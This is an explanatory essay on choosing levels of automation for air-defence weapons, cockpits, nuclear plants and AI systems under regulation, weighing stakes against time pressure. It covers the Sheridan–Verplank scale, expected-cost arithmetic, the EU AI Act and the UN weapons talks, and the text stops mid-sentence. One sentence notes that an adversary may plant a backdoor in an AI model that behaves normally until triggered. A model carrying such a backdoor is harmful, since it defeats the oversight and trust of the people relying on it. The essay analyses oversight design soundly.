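# Matching automation levels to situational risk and tempo in military and safety-critical systems

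## What it means to match automation to risk and tempo

In settings such as air defence, cockpits and power-station control rooms, people share dangerous tasks with machines, and designers must decide how much each machine may do alone. That decision is hardest where danger and time pressure change a great deal from one hour to the next. An air-defence crew aboard a warship can watch an empty screen for hours and then have a minute, or sometimes much less, to act. The American destroyer USS Carney spent months from late 2023 shooting down missiles and drones that Houthi forces in Yemen fired at ships in the Red Sea. Its commander said countering an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (Correll, 2024). CBS News reported that the crew of the USS Mason, another destroyer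 in the area, also had seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon.

Computers do most of the tracking and guiding of the interceptor, and the crew directs and monitors the computers instead of steering by hand. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a process through a computer that controls it directly. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, stress that the person deals with the computer only intermittently, giving commands and receiving feedback. With the undersea robot arms of the 1970s, for example, an operator could store a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, start the arm, watch it work, and take over by pulling on the control stick if something went wrong. The National Research Council, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), described a growing number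 of jobs that gave operators very high responsibility and very little to do.

### Levels and functions

The level of automation is how much of a function the machine performs without the human, from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale comes from research on those undersea arms, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints that version. The table below roughly follows it, with two right-hand columns added for terms that came into use separately.

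| Level | What the machine does | Mode | The human is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual | in the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | | in the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | | in the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | | in the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Management by consent | in the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Management by exception | on the loop |
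| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | | out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | | out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | | out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human | Fully automatic | out of the loop |

Under management by consent (level 5), the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the human approves. Under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless the human vetoes the action in the time allowed. Cummings and colleagues explain that the Patriot, the American surface-to-air missile system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, has a mode of each kind. On a calm day the two levels may feel much the same to the operator, but if the operator is too distracted or overloaded to respond, a missile gets through at level 5, while at level 6 the machine fires at whatever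 it has picked.

The "loop" terms are military shorthand and fit the scale only roughly. A person in the loop has to take a step before the machine acts, a person on the loop watches and can stop it, and a person out of the loop can do neither in time. Level 7 is borderline because the human learns of the first shot too late to prevent it but may be able to prevent the next, so some people would place it on the loop.

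In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank wanted their scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended it to guide system design. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did aim to guide design in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which presents its model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The model divides a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and gives each its own level of automation.

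Inagaki's examples from aviation make the division concrete:

- **Acquiring information.** An airliner may hold back its engine-fire bell during take-off until it has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds have passed since the take-off decision speed. The sensors have found the fire, and the machine controls when the crew hears of it.
- **Analysing it.** A terrain-warning display combines the aircraft's position, altitude and flight path with a map of the ground, and colours the terrain red, amber or green by its height relative to the aircraft.
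- **Deciding.** TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, picks a manoeuvre such as a climb and announces it to the pilots.
- **Acting.** TCAS has no mechanism for moving the controls, so the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. Inagaki puts it at level 4.

THAAD, a US Army air defence system for intercepting ballistic missiles, uses different levels of automation for different tasks. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe its automation as relatively high for acquiring information, analysing it and deciding, but low for acting, where a human controls the execution. This doesn't quite fit the paper's advice to keep the automation of decisions at a moderate level when lives are at risk, so that a person helps work out the decision and also makes the final choice, because the human check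 in THAAD comes at the last step. How much of the decision is left to the person depends on what he or she can find out before authorising the launch.

### Severity, uncertainty and time

People who call a situation "high-risk" may mean that the harm would be severe, that nobody is sure what is going on, or that there is hardly any time. These vary separately. When TCAS issues a climb advisory, a collision could kill everyone on board and the pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but there is usually little doubt about what to do, because unnecessary advisories are infrequent. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, developed over hours. Yet no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core, as Cummings and colleagues recount, and nothing indicated to the operators that a relief valve had stuck open. Hundreds of alarms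 went off within a very short period, and the operators fixed on several wrong explanations. Extra time would have helped them only if it had brought better information.

Situational risk is the probability and severity of harm in the present situation, whether from acting wrongly or from failing to act. A ship that fires on an unidentified track may destroy a friendly aircraft, but it may be sunk if it holds its fire. In January 2024 an anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, as Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday*. Harm can also come from a machine's failure to act. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a ground-proximity warning but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft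 hit the ground. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together.

Some simple arithmetic shows why both kinds of harm have to count. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching track is hostile, *A* the harm of firing on a track that is not hostile, and *N* the harm of holding fire on one that is. Suppose also that firing at a hostile track stops it. Firing then has the lower expected harm when

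*p* × *N* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *N*).

If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire once *p* passes one half. If both harms grow tenfold, the threshold is still one half. High stakes by themselves do not tell a crew whether to fire or to hold. They raise the price of being wrong about *p*, and so the value of a better estimate. On this reasoning a human adds safety to the extent that he or she can improve the estimate before the time runs out. (The calculation also assumes that one can put the loss of a warship and the loss of an airliner on a single scale, which many people would refuse to do.)

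Time has to be measured in two ways. The time budget is the time between detecting an event and the last moment at which a response still works. Operational tempo is how often events that need a decision arrive. Task & Purpose reported that the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two land-attack cruise missiles in one ten-hour period. That averages about one every 43 minutes, which is a slow tempo, but any one of them could have left the crew a very short time budget.

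The two measures interact. For example, a crew that needs 12 seconds to judge a track and has 20 seconds for each can handle a single missile with eight seconds to spare. If two arrive together and the crew takes them in turn, the second judgement is ready after 24 seconds, four seconds too late, even though 20 seconds is enough for either missile alone. The burden on an operator also depends on more than tempo. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Performance fell markedly at 16, at both the low and the high tempo.

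### Where the two simple rules collide

One rule of thumb is that a human should keep more control when the stakes are higher, and another is that the machine should do more on its own when there is less time to act. Both sound like common sense, and in many situations they do not conflict.

| | Ample time | Little time |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Undersea arm taking a nut off a bolt. Neither rule presses. | Photocopier in a hurry. The time rule favours automation, and the stakes rule does not object. |
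| **High stakes** | Chemical or nuclear process plant. The stakes rule favours human control, and there is time for it. | Phalanx gun on a warship. The stakes rule favours human control, and the time rule favours automation. |

The level of automation for the undersea arm can be chosen for convenience, because if the nut drops, the operator can try again. In an example Inagaki borrows from Parasuraman and colleagues, someone who needs five copies of a ten-page document quickly can let the photocopier sort and staple them or do both by hand, and the wrong choice wastes a few minutes. A process plant could do enormous damage, but as the National Research Council noted, a control action may take minutes or hours to have an effect, and that usually leaves a person time to think and consult others.

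The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre cannon that can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute and serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. In its fully autonomous mode, its computer identifies, tracks and engages a target without human intervention, according to Emirates 24/7's *4,500 Rounds Per Minute* (2026), a brief item that relays a report by the broadcaster WION. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers the last nautical mile in about two seconds. A designer who follows the stakes rule will want a person to approve any use of lethal force, but at that range the approval would come after the impact. A designer who follows the time rule will let the gun fire by itself, and no one will be able to correct it if it has picked the wrong target. Both designers are trying to prevent deaths, but the first is concerned about the harm from acting and the second about the harm from failing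 to act.

Risk and tempo do not fix the level of automation, even for people who agree about how bad the outcomes would be. TCAS and the Phalanx belong in the same cell of the grid, with hundreds of lives at stake and five seconds to respond. Yet TCAS stops at level 4 and leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, who may disregard an advisory when they are sure it is wrong, while the Phalanx in its autonomous mode operates well above that level. Part of the reason is presumably what the human can do in the time available. A pilot can climb, but a sailor has little hope of aiming a gun at something that close and that fast.

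### Long calm, sudden action

Military situations also change over time, which a grid of this kind does not show. Cummings and colleagues observe that military operations often consist of long periods of inactivity followed by intense periods of action with time-critical decisions. They expect performance to suffer in those intense periods, when it matters most, because the operator has to handle a sudden flood of information while reorienting to a new situation. They offer this as a general description, without measurements, but it fits the destroyers in the Red Sea well enough. A crew on a quiet watch has ample time and little at risk, but one radar contact can move it into the cell where the two rules conflict.

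This makes it hard to choose any fixed level. Cummings and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Charles Billings, write that too much automation erodes skill and situational awareness, and slows people in diagnosing a failure and taking over. Too little overloads them under time pressure and makes their work inconsistent. A level high enough for a missile attack may leave the crew with almost nothing to do for the rest of the watch, while one that keeps them busy through the quiet hours may overwhelm them during the attack.

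There are four competing views on how designers should match automation to risk and tempo. In the first, the level of automation depends on the stakes, and a person makes any decision where a mistake could kill. In the second, it depends on the time available, and the machine acts alone, within limits people set beforehand, when events move too fast for human judgment. In the third, the level changes during operation to suit the situation, either at the operator's command or through adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level itself according to a set criterion. Proponents of the fourth view doubt that a level is the right thing to specify. Shneiderman (2020), for example, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and urges designers to seek a high degree of both.

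## The case for more human control as stakes rise

Supporters of reducing automation as the stakes rise need to show only that a human check is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, not that people generally judge better than machines.

Suppose a machine's decisions are wrong with probability *q*, a person who checks them catches a share *r* of the errors, each error costs *C*, and each check costs *D* in time and attention. Checking is worthwhile when

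*r* × *q* × *C* > *D*.

If the machine errs once in a thousand decisions and the person catches half of the errors, checking pays as soon as an error costs more than 2,000 times as much as a check. A badly stapled document costs far less than that, and a missile fired at an airliner far more. Making the machine ten times as reliable raises the threshold to 20,000, which changes nothing for the airliner. (*r* has to be a net figure, because people also overrule machines that were right.)

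There are also reasons to expect *q* to rise with the stakes. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems in critical infrastructure can handle uncertainty that engineers can represent statistically, but perform poorly in cascading failures and crises that go beyond their training assumptions. An adversary may also have planted a backdoor, in which case the model seems to work normally until something triggers the backdoor. Designers mostly measure error rates under ordinary conditions, and those rates may be a poor guide to the rare conditions in which an error would do the most harm.

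In combat, the aim itself can also change. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* lists reasons why people will always need to be able to override lethal systems, including changes in the commander's goals, the danger of killing one's own side, and events that the automation cannot handle.

### A design procedure with upper limits

The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens turned this concern into a procedure for designers. The authors apply it to air traffic control, where a controller may have to separate two aircraft that are on course to pass too close to each other. It has four steps:

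1. The designer chooses which function to automate, for example predicting the conflict or selecting a manoeuvre to resolve it.
2. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for that function.
3. The designer asks what that level would do to the people involved: their workload, their awareness of the situation, their skills, and their complacency, which means trusting the machine so much that they stop checking it. In the paper's hypothetical example, people and system perform better at level 4 than they do manually, and worse above level 6. The acceptable range is then 4 to 6.
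4. The designer narrows the range by considering how reliable the automation is and what its mistakes would cost. The paper defines the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability.

A designer who finds a problem at either of the last two steps tries another level. The designer considers the stakes only at step 4, so a level can fail at step 3 even in a harmless job. When an error would do little harm, the paper favours a high level of automation, partly because people who had to take part in every trivial decision would have no attention left for the important ones.

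The paper's recommendations for air traffic control are upper limits, so designers may choose a lower level of automation as long as the system still does its job. They may highly automate the acquisition and analysis of information if the system proves reliable, but may highly automate decisions only when the risk is low. For all other decisions, the limit is level 4 (a single suggestion). For example, if bad weather forces an aircraft off its route, the computer can offer alternatives but should not choose among them without the controller.

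If designers do automate risky decisions to a higher level, the paper recommends keeping automation of the action at a moderate level, so that a person reviews each decision before it is carried out. THAAD, where a human controls the launch, seems to be an example of this second-best arrangement.

The paper's procedure is the best known for limiting automation by risk, but it also permits full automation for urgent decisions, even in some of the most dangerous situations. When sensors in a nuclear power plant detect certain serious faults, the control rods automatically drop into the core and stop the reaction. The paper justifies this on the grounds that an operator could not reliably respond in time to prevent an accident.

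### Why unreliable aids are a reason for caution

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) is less willing to let urgency justify automation. She accepts high levels of automation for tasks that need no flexibility and in which the system is unlikely to fail. She considers high levels inadvisable in air traffic control and military command and control, even though time is short, because outside constraints keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. She would give machines the monotonous work and keep the operator active in the decisions, so that together they can respond to events nobody planned for.

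I think this is compatible with the exception for the reactor, despite the apparent conflict. Engineers can work out in advance what to do when a reactor exceeds its limits, and dropping the rods is nearly always right, but they cannot do the same for every aircraft that fails to answer a radio call near a warship. On this reading, having little time to respond justifies a high level of automation only where the correct response is known beforehand and the machine can detect when it applies.

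Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, two of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, made a similar distinction in 2007 for soldiers who supervise several robots at once. (Their proposal is not official Army policy.) They would allow very high automation of information functions if necessary, but only moderate automation of decisions unless "100 percent reliability can be assured". They argue that operators given only information can still see the raw data and must weigh the options themselves, whereas operators given a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. They cite an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which wrong advice sharply reduced the accuracy of simulated battlefield decisions when the aid ranked or chose the options, but not when it only listed them with relevant facts.

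In the same experiment, when the advice was correct, accuracy improved more with decision aids than with information aids, and reliable decision aids made engagement decisions significantly faster. A commander who forgoes recommendations to avoid their occasional errors will therefore also decide more slowly when they would have been right.

It can also be hard to tell information from a decision. In an earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury, which the 2007 paper cites, a recommendation about a target's identity counted as decision automation. But identifying a target could equally be classed as analysis, which the proposal would let a machine do almost alone. If a display labels a track "hostile" and the standing orders are to fire on hostile tracks, the person who authorises the shot has little left to decide.

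### Turning the view into a rule

Organisations that must approve many systems tend to want something simpler than a design procedure. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) offer a matrix adapted from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. One axis is the model's influence, meaning the weight its output carries compared with other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which covers the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it does damage. The matrix assigns a risk category to each combination and a form of oversight to each category.

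| Model influence | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium: human in the loop | Medium-high: human in the loop | High: human in command |
| **Medium** | Low-medium: human on the loop | Medium: human in the loop | Medium-high: human in the loop |
| **Low** | Low: human on the loop | Low-medium: human on the loop | Medium: human in the loop |

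"Human in command" here means that a person keeps authority over the decision and the machine only supports it (level 4 or below). "Human in the loop" corresponds to level 5. In their examples, software that schedules hospital appointments needs only a supervisor, while a model that recommends whether to grant a bank loan needs a loan officer in command.

This is circular because the model's influence depends partly on how much the human does, which the matrix is supposed to determine. Once a loan officer is in command and weighs other evidence, the model's influence might drop from high to medium, and the same matrix would then require only approval. An organisation can avoid this by choosing to rate the system as it would behave with no human check.

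The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no fixed level. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it), override the output, and stop the system in a safe state.

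This rule is weaker than the 2000 paper's. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens use risk to limit how far a designer may automate a decision, whereas Article 14 takes the system's autonomy as given and requires oversight to adapt to it, among other factors. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. The article comes closest to setting a level of automation for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers it disproportionate.

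Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover a warship's gun, but it may cover an AI safety component in a city's gas supply. The EU's amending regulation postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For systems covered by product-safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

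It is also unclear how anyone will establish that oversight is commensurate with the risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but needs a trial to find out whether an operator would press it in time.

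### "Context-appropriate" control of weapons

For weapons, governments have looked for wording that demands human control without saying how much. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervision in real time, or control that people exercise beforehand by setting the system's operating parameters. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons, whose defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. In British usage, then, the context includes the time available as well as the stakes. (The American directive on autonomous weapons is similarly flexible and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

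Similar wording appears in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A July 2024 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", as quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). Article 36, a campaign group, equated the phrase with "meaningful human control" and argued that states must not permit any weapon without it. By the end of 2025, the wording in the negotiators' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, was "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

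Delegates did not agree on what "control" would require, though the word sounds stricter than "involvement". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, and which factors should determine the amount and timing of control. A gun that fires by itself within suitable limits people chose beforehand could comply if indirect control is enough, but its autonomous mode might be unlawful if direct control is required.

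The group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to a preparatory committee in a UN transcript. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks. The final report kept the link between human control and compliance with the law but dropped wording on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the properties someone would need to examine to judge whether limits set in advance are good enough. In another UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

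In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. The phrase "context-appropriate" gives a designer little help in choosing between level 5 and level 7, but states that want a strict limit and states that want a flexible one can both accept it, which probably helps explain why it has lasted.

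### An emergency shutdown in the matrix

An AI system might monitor a chemical reactor and shut it down if the reaction starts to run away. In the matrix, the model's influence is high because its output triggers the shutdown. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high because a missed runaway could burst the vessel. The risk category is therefore high, and a human must be in command. Someone who thought mainly about needless shutdowns, which waste a batch and idle the plant, might rate the consequence as medium, and the matrix would then call for human approval. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly want a human either in the loop or in command for production shutdowns.

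Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to check the readings and approve the shutdown. If the vessel will burst in 30 minutes, the operator can approve with more than 28 minutes to spare. If it will burst in 30 seconds, the approval comes a minute after the explosion. Both situations fall in the same cell because the matrix has no time axis. In the inequality at the start of this section, *D* is small in the slow case but includes the explosion in the fast case. When time is that short, the human check prevents some needless shutdowns but makes every necessary one too late.

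Time enters the matrix indirectly, through the chance of detecting an error before it does harm. The faster the harm follows, the harder the error is to catch, so the consequence rating rises and the matrix requires more human involvement when there is less time for it. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that oversight causes delay and may hinder urgent decisions. They respond that oversight should be proportionate to the risk and impact of the decision, but these are what the matrix already rates. They also want human confirmation or command for collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles, where there may be only a second or two to brake.

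Article 14's stop button has a related limitation, because stopping a machine is a good safeguard only when doing nothing is safe. For example, interrupting a machine whose job is to shut down a reactor leaves the reactor running.

The best reply is to add time to the criteria, as Sharma and Pursiainen do. They choose among four oversight modes based on response time, risk, the consequences of error and task complexity. Full automation is acceptable for balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, or for stopping a cascade of electrical failures, "where humans are physically too slow to act", provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety. Restoring service afterwards is a high-consequence decision that usually leaves time to think, so it needs human approval. In the 30-second reactor case, this approach would let the machine shut the reactor down, while people would set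 the temperature and pressure limits beforehand and decide when to restart.

Their "human in command" defines goals, safety limits and rules of engagement, and the machine operates within them. Under Kandikatla and Radeljić's definition of the term, the machine may only support a human decision. A warship's gun that fires by itself under limits the captain has set could satisfy the first definition but would fail the second. Two organisations could therefore both promise to keep a human in command and build systems at opposite ends of the automation scale.

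Once time is among the criteria, the presumption is that the level of automation should fall as the stakes rise, unless a person would be too slow and the designer can show that the machine is safe without one. The reactor can meet both conditions, because its sensors measure the temperature and pressure that matter. An air-defence system may meet only the first, because the crew may have only seconds to determine whether an approaching track is hostile, and nothing on board measures that. In that case a person is too slow and the machine is not reliable enough, and the designer cannot use the presumption to choose between them.

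## The case for more automation as time runs short

People who set the level of automation by the time available would include a human step only if there is time to complete it. If a crew needs 12 seconds to judge a track but has only five, requiring its approval is in effect deciding in advance not to fire.

The idea that machines should do the fast work is old. According to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951, which Inagaki reprints, machines are better at responding quickly to control signals, and people are better at judgment, improvisation and inductive reasoning. Inagaki adds that under time pressure people may find even the tasks they are good at difficult.

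A human approval step can also fit within the time available yet leave the operator no time to exercise judgment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes recommended by a machine exercises little or no judgment, and that people can also exercise judgment through automation. On this view, a captain exercises judgment beforehand by setting the operating envelope, the conditions (place, time, targets, speed, weather) within which an automated function may act.

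### How much time a missile leaves

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile is approaching three metres above the waves. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 25 km away, where the radar detects it. Suppose also that the ship needs 10 seconds to establish a track and that its interceptor flies for 15 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
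|---|---|---|
| Time to arrival from 25 km | 83 s | 25 s |
| Less interceptor flight | 15 s | 15 s |
| Time budget | 68 s | 10 s |
| Less tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a decision | 58 s | 0 s |

These figures are illustrative and slightly overstate the time available, because they assume the interceptor meets the missile at the ship's side. Each kilometre of clearance reduces that time by about three seconds against the slow missile and one second against the fast one.

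A crew with 58 seconds can work at level 5 and approve each shot. If the crew has no time, it cannot approve or veto a shot, so the lowest level that still protects the ship is 7, where the machine fires and then informs the crew.

If a crew usually needs 12 seconds to respond but sometimes needs 20, and an incoming missile leaves only 15, some responses will be late. The choice between levels 5 and 6 then depends on whether firing wrongly or failing to fire would do more harm.

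In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) favour management by consent for defence against hypersonic weapons, except when the time available is close to zero. They prefer it because they say it keeps operators engaged and so reduces automation bias. Both work for Monterey Technologies, an American company that specialises in designing human–machine systems. Their essay is a research proposal and gives no measurements of how short the time must be for the exception to apply.

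A salvo of slow missiles can rule out human approval just as a single fast missile does. A crew that needs 12 seconds to judge each missile can judge four in turn within the 58 seconds, but it would finish judging the fifth two seconds too late.

Designers can also give the crew more time. Against the fast missile, every extra kilometre of detection range adds a second, so a crew that needs 12 seconds must detect the missile at 37 km. Because of the horizon, a radar on the ship would have to be more than 50 metres above the water to detect it at that range, but one on an aircraft could do so easily. Faster interceptors and quicker tracking also give the crew more time. A navy that automates the decision because a person wouldn't have time to make it has often chosen, perhaps for good reasons of cost, not to pay for these improvements.

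### Comparing a machine with a hurried person

The case for automation is clear when a person can't respond in time. More often, a person can respond in time but judges badly because of the hurry, and the designer needs to know whether a machine would do better. In *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures* (2000), Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a way to decide this for failure detection, where either a person or a machine can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm.

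Their method compares the expected value of giving a task to a person with that of giving it to a machine. The designer estimates how often failures occur and what each correct and incorrect response is worth, and these numbers are the same for both. The designer then estimates the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. The task goes to whichever has the higher total.

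For air defence, a simplified form is enough:

cost per contact = *p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-fire rate × cost of a false fire

Here *p* is the share of contacts that are hostile. The cost of a miss includes the lost benefit of a successful interception, and the cost of a false fire includes the lost benefit of correctly holding fire.

In the table below, half of the contacts are hostile and each kind of error costs 1. All the error rates are invented.

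| Who decides | Miss rate | False-fire rate | Cost per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Hurried human | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Human with ample time | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Human with no time at all | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The machine's cost is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the hurried human's is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16. The machine fires wrongly more than twice as often as the hurried human, but the human misses so many real attacks that the machine is still far better overall. With ample time the human is the better choice. Nothing about the machine has changed between these rows, and neither have the stakes. Only the time available has. (The answer also depends on *p*, which may be hard to estimate, as a later section discusses.)

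This justifies the time rule better than machine speed alone does, and it also shows where the rule stops applying. With these rates, the hurried human becomes the better choice once firing wrongly is more than about 9.3 times as bad as missing an attack. Above 19.6 times, even the human with no time at all is better than the machine. That human never fires, so the ship would do better to leave the weapon switched off than to let it act alone.

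Finding the error rates is the hard part in practice. Inagaki reports that Sheridan later criticised Fitts's list because using it requires context-specific data, which mostly do not exist. The expected-value method needs the same kind of data. A navy can measure how often its machine misses test targets, but it can hardly measure how often a frightened crew would miss a real attack. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome might choose differently with the same numbers.

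### Rules that already follow the clock

Nuclear engineers have long applied a version of the time test. The fastest reactor faults set off an automatic shutdown, or trip. For slower faults, engineers have to show that the plant would survive, and their analysis may count on, or "credit", operator action only after a minimum time has passed. In Britain and Germany the usual minimum is about 30 minutes. In the United States, designers use the criteria for minimum response times in the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 to decide whether operators may start a safety system or it must start automatically.

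The rule allows operators to act during the first half-hour, but designers cannot rely on them to do so, and the plant must be able to get through that period without operators' help. The rule also does not protect the plant from operators who act early and wrongly. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically within minutes, and the operators throttled them back because they believed there was too much water in the system.

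Under the 30-minute standard, an air-defence crew with 58 seconds would get no credit. The comparison is a little unfair, since nuclear operators may have to diagnose a fault they have never seen, whereas the crew has rehearsed one narrow decision many times. But it suggests a stricter reading of "fits the time budget". Nuclear engineers ask whether operators could reliably do the job under stress and with confusing instruments, which is a harder test than whether a well-trained person could just manage it on a good day.

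TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, normally issues its advisory some 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest. A pilot who takes five seconds to respond is still in time, so the system can stop at level 4. An air traffic controller, who has to notice the conflict and speak to the crew, may well be too slow. In July 2002, near Überlingen in Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend just before their TCAS advised them to climb. They kept descending, while a cargo aircraft followed its own TCAS advisory to descend, and the two collided, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

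Automatic ground-collision avoidance goes further because it acts without the pilot's approval. The US Air Force began installing the system, known as Auto GCAS, in F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it.

An earlier warning would have given the pilot more time, but fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened early would keep interrupting them until they turned it off. The engineers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until a pilot who was aware of the ground would have pulled up. By then there is no time to ask the pilot, and the pilot's failure to act is good evidence that something is wrong.

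In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up as the student was coming round. The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. This is unusually good evidence for an automated safety system, since investigators can work out from the flight path where the aircraft would have hit the ground. (A full comparison of the kind Sheridan and Parasuraman describe would also need the number of unnecessary pull-ups.)

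Emergency autoland is for flights where the pilot may be unable to act. Garmin's version, which American regulators first certified in 2020, chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts the plan by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically. One reason for automatic activation is loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, a pilot without oxygen has roughly 30 to 60 seconds of useful consciousness, even though the aircraft may have fuel for another hour.

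In December 2025 the system landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver, its first complete use in a real emergency. It had started automatically after the cabin lost pressure. The Royal Australian Air Force presents the landing as a case of trusted automation preserving people's freedom to decide. That fits the operator's account that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, partly because of the mountains and icing conditions. The landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but it did not rescue anyone who was incapacitated, and one success is weak evidence about its failure rate.

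### The American provision for urgent defence

American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also treats urgent defence as a special case. The directive bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz stressed in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense. But it requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

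An autonomous weapon, in the directive's sense, is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Before formal development of such a weapon begins, three senior officials normally have to approve it, and three have to approve it again before the forces may use it. A weapon for defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" can skip this senior review if it meets the following conditions:

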